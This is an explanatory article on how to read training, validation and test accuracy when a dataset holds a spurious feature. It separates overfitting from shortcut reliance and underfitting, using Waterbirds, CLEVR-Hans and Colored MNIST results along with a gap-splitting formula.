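# Reading training, validation and test accuracy under spurious correlations: underfitting, overfitting or shortcut reliance

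## Training, validation and test data when a spurious feature is present

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories. A training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels on a collection of examples, called the training set. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over those examples, where loss measures how wrong an answer is. Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on examples that the algorithm did not use, and compare it with the accuracy on the training set to work out what went wrong.

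That comparison is harder to interpret when the training data contain a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in those data but is irrelevant to the intended task. The usual example is the background of a photograph. A hypothetical classifier separates waterbirds from landbirds. In its training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The validation photographs are divided equally among the four combinations of bird type and background. The classifier scores 100% on the training set and 77% on the validation set.

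The bird classifier's 23-point drop from training to validation accuracy could come from either of two changes: the validation photographs are new, and their backgrounds no longer go with the labels. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a training error far below the validation error indicates overfitting, while large errors on both sets with little gap between them indicate underfitting. By that rule the classifier overfits. Its scores resemble a plain case of overfitting in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), where a network trained on only 12 noisy images of plus signs and circles reaches 100% on those images and 72.7% on 150 validation images. In that example, however, the validation images differ from the training images only in being new. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) lists the inference from "training accuracy is higher" to "my model is overfitting"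 among students' common mistakes, and a spurious feature makes that mistake easy to make.

### What each split is for

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes how developers divide their examples into training, validation and test data. They use the training data to fit the model's parameters. They use the validation data to make choices about training, such as the model's architecture, when to stop, and the strength of regularisation (any technique that discourages too close a fit to the training examples). They use the test data only after making all those choices. A subset used to decide when to stop training is validation data, whatever it is called. The model's score on that subset is also likely to be slightly too high, since the developer picked the model that did well on it.

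Randomly dividing one dataset gives the training, validation and test sets the same make-up, so a spurious feature that is correlated with the label in the training set is also correlated with it in the other two. We call any set with this correlation a confounded split, and a set of examples from the training distribution that were not used in training a confounded held-out set. We use "confounded" loosely. In causal inference, a confounder is a common cause of two other things, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the term for that meaning. In the bird example, the confounder in this strict sense would be the bird's own traits, which determine both its habitat and its type.

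Those traits are also the core feature, the property that the intended solution uses. Habitat and type are linked in nature, since waterbirds spend more time near water. Other spurious features come from how people collect data. If one photographer supplied all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the label just as well.

### Groups and exceptions in Waterbirds

The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built from two existing photograph collections. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of each bird type on its matching background.

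Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, a group being all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. *SAGE* (2026) gives the number of images in each:

| Group | Background and label | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | agree | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | conflict | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | conflict | 56 | 133 | 642 |
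| Waterbird on water | agree | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

The spurious feature points to the correct label in an agreeing example and to the wrong label in a conflicting one. *Learning from Failure* (2020) calls these examples "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", based on whether the unintended rule would classify them correctly. The Waterbirds training set has 4,555 agreeing images and 240 conflicting ones. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, just over 1% of the total. Getting all 56 wrong would barely change a model's average accuracy on data with these proportions, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

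For validation and test, Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the label. A set with this property is a balanced split. They did this because a validation set with the training proportions would contain about 13 waterbirds on land, far too few to measure accuracy reliably. They stress that this is unusual, since a developer would typically divide the available training data at random and get a validation set as skewed as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the sets because they made the images themselves. They could not produce more examples of the rare groups in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender.

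"Balanced" refers only to the backgrounds. *SAGE* describes the Waterbirds validation and test sets as "approximately group-balanced", which overstates the balance, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about three and a half to one in both. A program that always answered "landbird" would score about 78%. An accuracy of 77% on the actual Waterbirds validation set would therefore be very poor, whereas in the made-up case, with equal numbers of each bird type, guessing yields 50%. The evaluation set in *Learning from Failure* avoids the problem by having the same number of examples for every combination of label and spurious feature.

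The average test accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues report for Waterbirds is also easy to misread. They compute the accuracy in each group and weight the groups by their share of the training set, so the figure estimates how the model would do on confounded data, not the share of the 5,794 test images it gets right. Someone who took it for accuracy on a balanced split would think the model much more robust than it is.

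### Where the correlation breaks

Other datasets keep the correlation in the validation set and break it only in the test set. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, did this in CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. In the three-class version, a scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is grey in all of that class's training and validation images but has a random colour in the test images. The second class requires a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation images but may be metal or rubber in the test images. The third class has no such correlation. Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images.

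A fall in accuracy from training to validation can have different causes in the two layouts. In CLEVR-Hans, the validation images are new but the cube is still grey, so the fall cannot come from a broken link between colour and class. That break lowers accuracy only between validation and test, where an ordinary network shows a large further fall. In Waterbirds, the validation images are new and the link between background and class is also broken, and the published dataset has no confounded held-out set to separate the two effects. The made-up classifier's data follow the Waterbirds layout. A high validation score suggests that a classifier does not rely on the background in Waterbirds, but it gives no evidence about whether a classifier relies on colour in CLEVR-Hans.

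The training sets also differ in whether they contain exceptions to the spurious correlation. Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird, and a model that relies on the background has a higher training loss because it misclassifies them. In the first CLEVR-Hans class, every large cube in the training images is grey, so requiring the cube to be grey doesn't increase a model's training loss.

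Some test sets, called inverted splits, reverse the correlation. One task in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. Müller and Berens selected training images so that 95% followed one pairing of sex and diagnosis. They then tested each model on the dataset's own test set, a balanced selection from it, and an inverted selection in which 95% of the images had the pairings that were rare in training. A model that ignores the patient's sex should do about equally well on all three, whereas one that depends on it should do worst on the inverted images, where the association from training is usually wrong. *Spawrious* (2023) applies the same kind of reversal to image backgrounds.

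A dataset's make-up can differ in each split. In the coloured handwritten digits used in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), the training ratio of red to green is 8 to 2 for one class and 2 to 8 for the other. The ratio is even in validation, and the test set reverses the association. A model that relies on colour would lose accuracy from training to validation and again from validation to test, without any overfitting.

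### Where a rule stops working

Underfitting, overfitting and shortcut reliance correspond to decision rules that fail at different points. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts rules this way and illustrates the approach with a small example, in which a network learns to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

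Some rules fail even on the training pictures. For example, "answer star whenever there is a white pixel" fails because both shapes contain white pixels. A model that uses such a rule is underfitting, meaning that its training accuracy is lower than the task allows.

A model can also overfit, which means it does better on the training examples than on new examples from the same distribution. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores each training picture with its label and can't classify any other. Overfitting often comes from memorisation, in which the model fits an example through details peculiar to it, such as a speck of noise in one corner, that don't help with other examples. The validation photographs of the made-up bird classifier come from a different distribution than the training photographs, so lower accuracy on them doesn't necessarily mean the model has overfit.

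At least three rules work on both the training pictures and new pictures with the same arrangement, so accuracy on these pictures doesn't show which rule a model uses. It could go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, their network fell to random guessing, so it had learned position. This is shortcut reliance, in which a model bases its predictions on the spurious feature and its accuracy depends on whether the correlation still holds. Moving the shapes would not have revealed a network that counted white pixels, because detecting that requires pictures in which the sizes vary. In general, a balanced split tests only for reliance on the feature it balances.

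The rule based on shape still works after all these changes and is the one people intend, but nothing in the training pictures shows that it is the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder" and that a network cannot infer it from the training data. Their network would suit someone who wanted a position detector. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly points out that a developer might want to classify birds by habitat, which would make the background the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

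Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that the developer has limited control over which one the algorithm finds. In the machine-learning papers they surveyed, very few authors relied on a causal definition of "spurious". Most judged a correlation by other standards, such as its relevance to the task or whether a human would use it. Diagnosing shortcut reliance therefore requires deciding what the model was for, whereas diagnosing overfitting requires only two sets of labelled examples from one source. The experiments in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) produced several models that behaved differently on shifted data but performed similarly on data resembling the training set, so validation on such data was not a reliable way to choose among them.

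A real model can fit more than one category, because it can handle some examples in one way and the rest in another. In the stars-and-moons pictures, position predicts every training label. In the made-up bird data, background predicts only 95% of the training labels, yet the classifier scored 100% in training. It must have classified the conflicting photographs some other way, perhaps by using the bird itself and perhaps by memorising them. If it memorised them, it both relies on a shortcut and overfits, and neither problem alone explains the whole 23-point gap. *Echoes* (2023) describes this combination in models trained on biased data. As training went on, the models overfitted to the conflicting examples, and the error fell in every group of the training set. Early in training, they had not fully learned even the spurious features and still made mistakes on agreeing examples, so a model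 stopped at that point can be underfitting while already relying on the shortcut.

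## Splitting the gap into an overfitting part and a shortcut part

The made-up bird classifier's 23-point gap has two possible causes, new photographs and changed backgrounds. Also measuring accuracy on a confounded held-out set is enough to show how much each contributes. The developer creates this set by holding out a random sample of the original photographs and training on the rest. In the held-out photographs, 95% of the birds still have the matching background, so any drop from training accuracy is overfitting. Any further drop on the validation photographs comes from the changed backgrounds.

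### The gap formula

Let p be the share of agreeing examples in the training data, which is 0.95 for the birds, and let q be their share in the evaluation set, which is 0.5 when the set is balanced between two backgrounds. Let A be the classifier's accuracy on new agreeing examples and B its accuracy on new conflicting examples. Both use new examples because a classifier that has memorised its conflicting training photographs can get all of those right and still have a low B.

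Accuracy on any set of new examples is the average of A and B, weighted by how common the two kinds of example are:

Confounded held-out accuracy = pA + (1 − p)B

Evaluation accuracy = qA + (1 − q)B

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves (p − q)A from the agreeing examples and −(p − q)B from the conflicting ones. The difference is therefore (p − q)(A − B). If T is the training accuracy, the whole gap is:

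T − evaluation accuracy = [T − confounded held-out accuracy] + (p − q)(A − B)

The bracket is the overfitting part of the gap, and the product after it is the shortcut part. In the product, p − q depends only on the data and measures how much the mix of examples has changed. A − B depends on the model and measures how much less accurate it is when the background suggests the wrong label. If a model ignores the background, A equals B and the shortcut part is zero, however much the mix changes. The shortcut part is also zero for a model that relies only on the background if q equals p, which is why a validation set split off at random can't reveal that reliance.

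The factor p − q depends on the data, not the model, so the same model can have a small or a large shortcut part depending on the evaluation set. When p is 0.95, A − B is multiplied by 0.45 on a balanced set (q = 0.5) and by 0.9 on an inverted set with q = 0.05. Dividing the shortcut part by p − q gives A − B, which is the better quantity for comparing models across datasets.

The derivation uses the same A and B in both lines, so it assumes that only the mix of agreeing and conflicting examples changes. If the evaluation photographs also came from a worse camera, A and B would be lower, and the shortcut part would wrongly include that loss. A change in the proportion of bird types could also distort the shortcut part if one type is easier to recognise. This hardly matters in Waterbirds, because landbirds make up 77% of the agreeing training images, 77% of the conflicting ones and 78% of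 the test images. Where the proportions differ, the calculation still works if it is done group by group, by multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of the training set minus its share of the evaluation set and adding up the results.

### Four models at p = 0.95

The table gives percentages for four invented models, all trained on data in which 95% of the examples agree. Only 5% agree in the inverted set.

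| Model | A | B | Training | Confounded held-out | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitted | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Overfitted, no shortcut | 77 | 77 | 100 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Shortcut with memorised exceptions | 99 | 55 | 100 | 96.8 | 77 | 57.2 |
| Pure shortcut | 100 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 50 | 5 |

The underfitted model has no gap, and its problem shows only in its low training accuracy. The overfitted model loses 23 points on new photographs and no more when the backgrounds change. The model with memorised exceptions loses 3.2 points on new photographs with the old mix and another 19.8 on the balanced set, which is 0.45 times the 44-point difference between A and B. The pure shortcut model answers by background alone, so it makes the same mistakes on old and new photographs and has no overfitting part. It loses 45 points on the balanced set. Its training accuracy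 of 95% is below the 100% that the task allows, so by the earlier definition it also underfits.

The overfitted model and the model with memorised exceptions both have 100% accuracy in training and 77% on the balanced set. Those are the only two accuracies given for the bird classifier, so it could be either model or something in between. A balanced accuracy of 77% requires only that A and B add up to 154. At one extreme, both are 77 and all 23 points of the gap are overfitting. At the other, A is 100 and B is 54, so the confounded held-out accuracy is 97.7% and the overfitting part is only 2.3 points. The two reported figures don't favour either extreme. The developer's next step depends on which model it is. More photographs of the same kind are the obvious thing to try for the overfitted model, whereas the model with memorised exceptions probably needs more birds on the "wrong" background.

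An inverted set can replace the missing confounded held-out set, because the balanced and inverted accuracies are enough to solve for A and B and then calculate the confounded held-out accuracy. The overfitted model gets 77% on the inverted set, and the model with memorised exceptions gets 57.2%. When all three sets are available, they can also be used to check the assumption behind the formula. If the inverted set exactly reverses the training proportions, the balanced accuracy has to be halfway between the other two, as 77% is between 96.8% and 57.2%. A balanced accuracy far from the midpoint means that something other than the proportions has changed.

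The size of the two parts depends on the order of the changes. The formula first swaps in new photographs and then changes the mix. Suppose the developer instead changes the mix first, by giving the agreeing and conflicting groups of training photographs equal weight. The model with memorised exceptions classifies every photograph in both groups correctly, so its training accuracy stays at 100%. The entire 23-point gap then appears when new photographs replace the training ones.

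Sagawa and colleagues describe their own networks in this second way. The networks had fitted even the rarest training group almost perfectly, so they attribute the low worst-group accuracy to differences between groups in how much accuracy falls from training to test. Their description is compatible with the formula, and both orders are mathematically valid. But overfitting means doing worse on new examples from the same distribution, and only the order in the formula measures that directly. With that order, however, the overfitting part can look harmless. In the model with memorised exceptions, accuracy on conflicting photographs falls by 45 points from training to held-out data, but this adds only 2.25 points to the gap because such photographs are 5% of the total.

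### Ng's training dev set

Engineers also use this technique for problems that don't involve spurious features. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for teams that build machine-learning products, Andrew Ng (2018) recommends holding back part of the training data as a "training dev set". ("Dev set", short for development set, is Ng's term for the validation set.) In his running example, a team building an app that finds pictures of cats trains on images from the internet and from users' phones, but validates only on phone images because those are what the app will have to handle.

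In one of Ng's numerical examples, the cat detector has an error of 1% on the training set, 1.5% on the training dev set and 10% on the dev set. People make almost no mistakes on this task. Half a point of the rise from 1% to 10% comes from the images being new, and the other 8.5 points come from their being a different kind of image. Without the training dev error, the whole rise would look like severe overfitting. Ng calls the 8.5-point part "data mismatch" and suggests making the training data more like the dev data.

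Data mismatch includes more than shortcut reliance. Phone pictures tend to be blurrier and more poorly lit than pictures on websites. A detector that relied on ears and whiskers, as intended, could still fail on photographs too blurred to show them, and Ng's subtraction would give the same 8.5 points as for a detector that relied on the sofa. The subtraction measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the two sources. It equals the shortcut part only when the sources differ solely in their mix of agreeing and conflicting examples, which is possible to arrange in an artificial dataset but usually not in pictures collected through an app.

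As a partial check, Ng suggests having people label some of the phone images and measuring their error rate. If people also make more mistakes on the phone images, those images are harder, and some of the lost accuracy is not due to what the detector learned.

### CLEVR-Hans

Unlike Waterbirds, CLEVR-Hans has a confounded held-out set. In its validation scenes, as in training, the first class's cubes are grey and the second class's spheres are metal, and these properties vary only in the test scenes. Stammer and colleagues trained two kinds of model on CLEVR-Hans. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard image classifier that works from the pixels. The other was a "neuro-symbolic" model, which first converts the picture into a list of objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position, and then uses that list to choose a class. The table shows average accuracy over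 five runs for the three-class version and for a seven-class version in which four classes are confounded.

| Model and dataset | Confounded validation | Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, three classes | 99.55 | 70.34 | 29.2 |
| Neuro-symbolic, three classes | 98.55 | 81.71 | 16.8 |
| CNN, seven classes | 96.09 | 84.50 | 11.6 |
| Neuro-symbolic, seven classes | 96.88 | 90.97 | 5.9 |

In the three-class version, the overfitting part of the CNN's gap is at most 0.45 points, because training accuracy can't exceed 100%. The further drop from validation to test accuracy is 29.2 points. Validation accuracy may be slightly too high, because Stammer and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, but that could hardly account for 29 points.

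They conclude from high validation accuracy and low test accuracy that "it is fair to assume" a model focuses on the confounding factors. This pattern rules out memorisation as the main cause, because the models had seen neither the validation scenes nor the test scenes. It doesn't show which change in the test scenes lowered accuracy, and the three-class version had two planted changes, the colour of the cube and the material of the sphere.

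Their results by class answer that question. On the test set, the neuro-symbolic model got 53.0% of the first class right, which is the class with the grey cube. With three classes of equal size and an overall accuracy of 81.7%, the other two must average about 96%, so the first class accounts for roughly 86% of all the errors. The CNN also had trouble mainly with the grey cube, and apparently not with the material of the sphere. The inference therefore holds for colour, but it would be wrong to conclude that the models relied on both planted features.

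Stammer and colleagues also tested the effect of the colour directly by retraining the neuro-symbolic model with a penalty for using grey in any decision. Its accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%. This is good evidence that grey caused the errors, even though results varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 8 to 10 points). The penalty was less effective as a remedy, because overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which means that the average for the other two classes fell from about 96% to about 83%.

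*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) repeats the test with a different model and with simpler classes, each defined by a single object. The model learned a set of object properties from unlabelled pictures, and a classifier used those properties to predict the class. Accuracy was 99.22% on confounded validation scenes and 79.29% on the test scenes. Test accuracy improved when the researchers set the properties that stood for grey to zero and retrained the classifier. They did this with only one model, but the result is consistent with the penalty experiment.

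The drop is much smaller with seven classes than with three, for both kinds of model. Stammer and colleagues suggest that with more classes, more scenes from other classes happen to contain a large grey cube, so grey is a weaker clue to the first class. If they are right, training favoured the shortcut less. The CNN's 29-point drop is not a property of CNNs in general.

The same paper opens with an example that lacks the confounded held-out accuracy. It uses coloured handwritten digits, where each digit has its own colour in training and the test set shuffles or reverses the colours. A small CNN reached 100% in training and 23% on the test set, and Stammer and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned colour. They are almost certainly right, but these two figures alone aren't enough to show it, just as 100% and 77% aren't enough to diagnose the bird classifier. We also need to know that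 small networks recognise new handwritten digits very well when colour plays no role, which makes it hard to believe that this one could only memorise.

### Averages weighted to the training mix

If the evaluation examples have group labels, one can measure A and B on the balanced set and calculate pA + (1 − p)B without a separate held-out set. Sagawa and colleagues do this calculation with four groups when they weight the Waterbirds average to the training mix. Their average can therefore stand in for the missing confounded held-out accuracy, and subtracting it from training accuracy gives the overfitting part.

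Their standard ERM network had 100% training accuracy, a weighted test average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The overfitting part is 2.7 points. The total loss on the balanced test images must be larger than that, because even the smallest groups make up 11% of the test set, so getting 40% of one group wrong lowers accuracy by at least 4.4 points. The two published test figures and the group sizes imply that the network classified between about 80% and 94% of the test images correctly. The shortcut part could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to about 18 points, and narrowing that range requires the other groups' accuracies.

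Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which kept it from fitting the training set perfectly. Training accuracy was 97.6%, the weighted test average 95.7% and the worst-group accuracy 21.3%. These results are close to those of the pure shortcut model in the table of invented models. The weighted average is only 1.6 points lower than the standard network's, although this network misclassifies nearly four in five images in its worst group.

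Other papers appear to report the plain average, in which every test image counts once. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compares many training methods on the same datasets, reports that ERM on Waterbirds has an average accuracy of 84.1%, a balanced accuracy (which counts the two bird types equally) of 83.1%, and a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. This network looks 13 points worse than the one with 97.3% by average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy is 9 points higher.

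### Why one table gives ERM both 97.3% and 83.5%

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) seems to include both kinds of figure in a single table, which lists ERM on Waterbirds twice. Among methods that may use group labels in the validation set, ERM has an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Among methods without any group labels, it has 83.5% and 66.4%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that group labels raise average accuracy by about 14 points, although ERM can use them only to choose settings and decide when to stop.

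Weighting is a more likely explanation. The 97.3% can't be a plain average over the published test set. With a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, the network gets 27.4% of at least 642 images wrong, which caps the plain average at 97.0% even if every other answer is correct. The 83.5%, however, looks like a plain average. For a weighted average to be that low, the network would have to misclassify about 15% of the agreeing images, far more than one would expect when the background helps it.

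Different weighting could also produce two such averages. For example, a network with 98.8% accuracy on agreeing images and 68.2% on conflicting ones would have a weighted average of 97.3% and a plain average of 83.5%.

Even so, the two rows can't describe the same network. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on how the groups are weighted, and it differs by six points between the rows. The higher row's worst-group accuracy of 72.6% and weighted average of 97.3% also imply a plain average of at least 85.6%, so that network's plain average couldn't be 83.5%.

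*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023), an earlier paper that shares several authors with Bayat and colleagues' paper, has the same two rows, with identical figures for Waterbirds and three other datasets. It labels the 97.3% row "original numbers", meaning numbers from earlier work, and leaves the 83.5% row unmarked. The original numbers probably come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which tested on the same four datasets and used Sagawa and colleagues' version of Waterbirds. Bayat and colleagues say that all their ERM results come from their own implementation, which seems inconsistent with the 97.3% row coming from earlier work.

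*Discovering environments with XRM* also has an unmarked ERM row for when group labels are available, with 83.8% average accuracy and 66.4% worst-group accuracy. These are nearly the same as the figures without labels, so the labels explain almost none of the 14 points. The weighting probably explains most of them, and the rest comes from comparing networks that different teams trained. Subtracting 83.5 from 97.3 therefore doesn't give the shortcut part of ERM's gap on Waterbirds, because both averages have to come from the same network.

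## Recognising underfitting, and the best accuracy a model could reach

Underfitting lowers training accuracy itself, while the gap formula only accounts for drops from that accuracy. The underfitted model in the table of four invented models scored 70% on every set. That score is low only if a better one was possible, as it was for clear photographs of birds. If a coin toss had decided 60% of the labels, 70% would have been the best accuracy any model could be expected to reach.

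### Three ceilings

Here, a ceiling is the highest average accuracy any rule can achieve on new examples from the training distribution. Memorisation can raise accuracy above the ceiling, but only on the training examples.

When the data contain a spurious feature, accuracy has three ceilings. The overall ceiling is the accuracy of the best predictor that may use everything in the input, including the spurious feature. The core-only ceiling is the accuracy of the best predictor that ignores the spurious feature, and the shortcut-only ceiling is the accuracy of the best predictor that uses only the spurious feature. In the made-up bird data, the overall and core-only ceilings are both 100%, because the bird is always visible and always determines the label. The shortcut-only ceiling is 95%.

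The overall ceiling is never below the other two, and it can be above both. Suppose leaves hide the bird in 10% of the photographs. A predictor that uses only the bird, and guesses when it is hidden, gets 95% right, the same as one that uses only the background. A predictor that uses the bird when it is visible and the background otherwise gets 99.5%. A training accuracy of 95% on these photographs could therefore come from a model that uses the bird as the developer wanted, or from one that has learned nothing about birds.

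Nobody knows the exact ceilings for real photographs. Researchers often use human accuracy to estimate the core-only ceiling, although people can see the background too. In artificial data with a known amount of noise, all three ceilings can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built such a dataset from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 a preliminary label of 0 and the digits 5 to 9 a label of 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random to get the final labels. They then coloured each image red or green, with red standing for a final label of 1. The colour agrees with the final label in 90% of the images in one training environment (a batch of data produced under one set of conditions) and in 80% in the other. It agrees in only 10% of the images in the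 test environment, which is therefore an inverted split.

The random label flips limit the accuracy a model can reach using the core feature alone. A digit's shape reveals its preliminary label but not whether that label was flipped. The best predictor that ignores colour therefore answers with the preliminary label. It is right 75% of the time in both training and test, because the flip rate is the same everywhere.

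A predictor that uses only colour gets 90% and 80% accuracy in the two training environments, or 85% on the pooled data if the environments are equally large. It gets 10% in the test environment.

Combining the digit with the colour can't improve on 85% accuracy. The choice between the two clues matters only when they point to different labels. In the pooled training data, the colour is right and the digit wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of images, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. When the clues disagree, then, the colour is right about 65% of the time. The best predictor on the pooled data therefore gives the same answers as the colour rule, and the overall ceiling equals the shortcut-only ceiling. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same result with a version of the problem that reduces each image to two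 bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. In that solution, the digit changes the predictor's confidence but never its answer. An ERM network that learns the colour rule therefore does well on average training loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on these data, ten times for each method. Their proposed method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), searches for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Colour doesn't qualify because its reliability differs between the two. They also trained a network with ERM on grayscale copies of the images, as an "oracle" that can't use colour.

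| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Best colour-blind predictor (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The grayscale network's training accuracy is 1.5 points below the best a network can reach without using colour or memorising, even though it gets more than a quarter of its training images wrong, which would clearly be underfitting on most image tasks. Its test accuracy is 2 points below the same limit. Mistaking a low digit for a high one lowers the chance of being right from 75% to 25%, so a 2-point shortfall means the network makes this mistake on about 4% of images.

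IRM's training accuracy is 16.6 points lower than ERM's, but its network is much closer to the intended solution. It still relies somewhat on colour. If none of the 3.9-point drop from training to test accuracy is due to overfitting, dividing the drop by p − q (0.75 here) gives an accuracy gap of about 5 points between images whose colour agrees with the label and images whose colour conflicts with it.

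The 66.9% is probably inflated, however. Kamath and colleagues point out that IRM's settings came from a search that used accuracy in the test environment, while ERM's settings were arbitrary. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) measured the effect of choosing settings this way, using DomainBed, a test bench that trains models on all environments but one and tests them on the one left out. When the researchers chose settings with data from the test environment, IRM averaged 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM 58.5%. When they used only held-out data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0%.

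ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is above the overall ceiling of 85%. With tens of thousands of training images, luck explains a fraction of a point at most, so at least about 2 points must come from memorised images. The test accuracy suggests slightly more. The network scored 17.1% where the colour rule scores 10%, as it would if it followed the digit in about 11% of the images where digit and colour disagree. Doing the same on new images from the training distribution would lower its accuracy there to about 83.9%. On that estimate, overfitting accounts for 3.5 points of the 70-point gap between training and test accuracy, and reliance on colour accounts for the rest.

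The ceilings change with the training mix, even when the network and the digits stay the same. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists ERM's DomainBed results on Colored MNIST separately for each environment left out of training. ERM scores 10.0% when the inverted environment is left out, the same as the colour rule. It scores 71.7% or 72.9%, close to the grayscale oracle, when either of the others is left out. Training then includes the inverted environment, so the colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images and the digit is the better guide. These higher scores show that the network was able to recognise digits in all three cases. The three scores average 51.5%, which is close to chance even though none of the individual scores is.

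Kamath and colleagues also examine a case in which the digit is the stronger clue. They flip only 10% of the labels, and the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The core-only ceiling is then 90% and the shortcut-only ceiling 77.5%. The best predictor on the pooled data always follows the digit, so its accuracy is 90% both in training and when the colours reverse. Its loss, however, rises from about 0.15 to 0.28 because the colour still affects its confidence, a dependence that comparing accuracies would not reveal. A colour-blind predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both cases.

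### Training accuracy that stops at p

Any model that uses only the spurious feature has a training accuracy of p, like the pure shortcut model in the table of invented models. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports a network that came very close to this. Its Colored MNIST has the same colour proportions but only 20% flipped labels, so the core-only ceiling is 80%, and the colour rule scores 85% in training and 10% in test. The ERM network scored 84.5% and 10.6%. (The paper describes colouring the images before flipping the labels, but then no predictor could average below 20% in test, so the images must have been coloured afterwards, as Arjovsky and colleagues did.) The match with the colour rule on both sets is much stronger evidence that the network relied on colour than the training accuracy alone, since many other mixtures of errors would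 also give 84.5%.

Whether such a model is underfitting depends on the overall ceiling. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule reaches that ceiling, so a network could get the conflicting images right only by memorising them or by getting a larger number of agreeing ones wrong. In the bird data, where the ceiling is 100%, a classifier that stops at 95% has fitted the agreeing photographs and underfitted the conflicting ones. Longer training or a larger network may raise its accuracy above 95%.

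A training accuracy of 95% can reflect ordinary mistakes or reliance on a shortcut, though many projects would accept it without checking which. If the training examples have background labels, it is easy to check by measuring accuracy separately on the examples whose background agrees with the class label and those whose background conflicts with it. Ordinary mistakes, spread evenly, give about 95% on both groups, while a pure shortcut gives 100% on the agreeing examples and 0% on the conflicting ones. The strongly regularised Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues was not far from the second pattern.

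### Why weak models have small gaps

Liu and colleagues proposed KerHRM, a method that sorts the training data into environments by itself and then looks for features whose link to the label is stable across them. On Colored MNIST it scored 65.4% in training and 64.8% in test. Of all the methods they tried, it had the smallest gap (0.6 points) and the highest test accuracy. KerHRM evidently makes little use of colour. But its accuracy is about 15 points below the 80% that a predictor ignoring colour could reach, so it underfits badly, which can't be seen from the gap. Distributionally robust optimisation, in the same comparison, had almost the same training accuracy (64.4%) but fell to 41.9% in test. A low training accuracy therefore limits how large the gap can be but doesn't guarantee a small one.

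A model that guesses at random does not lose accuracy when the correlation breaks, and a model slightly better than chance can lose only a little. This matters for CLEVR-Hans because several papers measure robustness by the drop in accuracy from the confounded validation set to the test set.

The core-only ceiling there is 100%, because the class rules determine every label and Stammer and colleagues generated the scenes so that none satisfies two complete rules. In *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021), a program given the true class rules from the start came close, scoring above 98% on every split of the three-class version and above 92% on the seven-class version.

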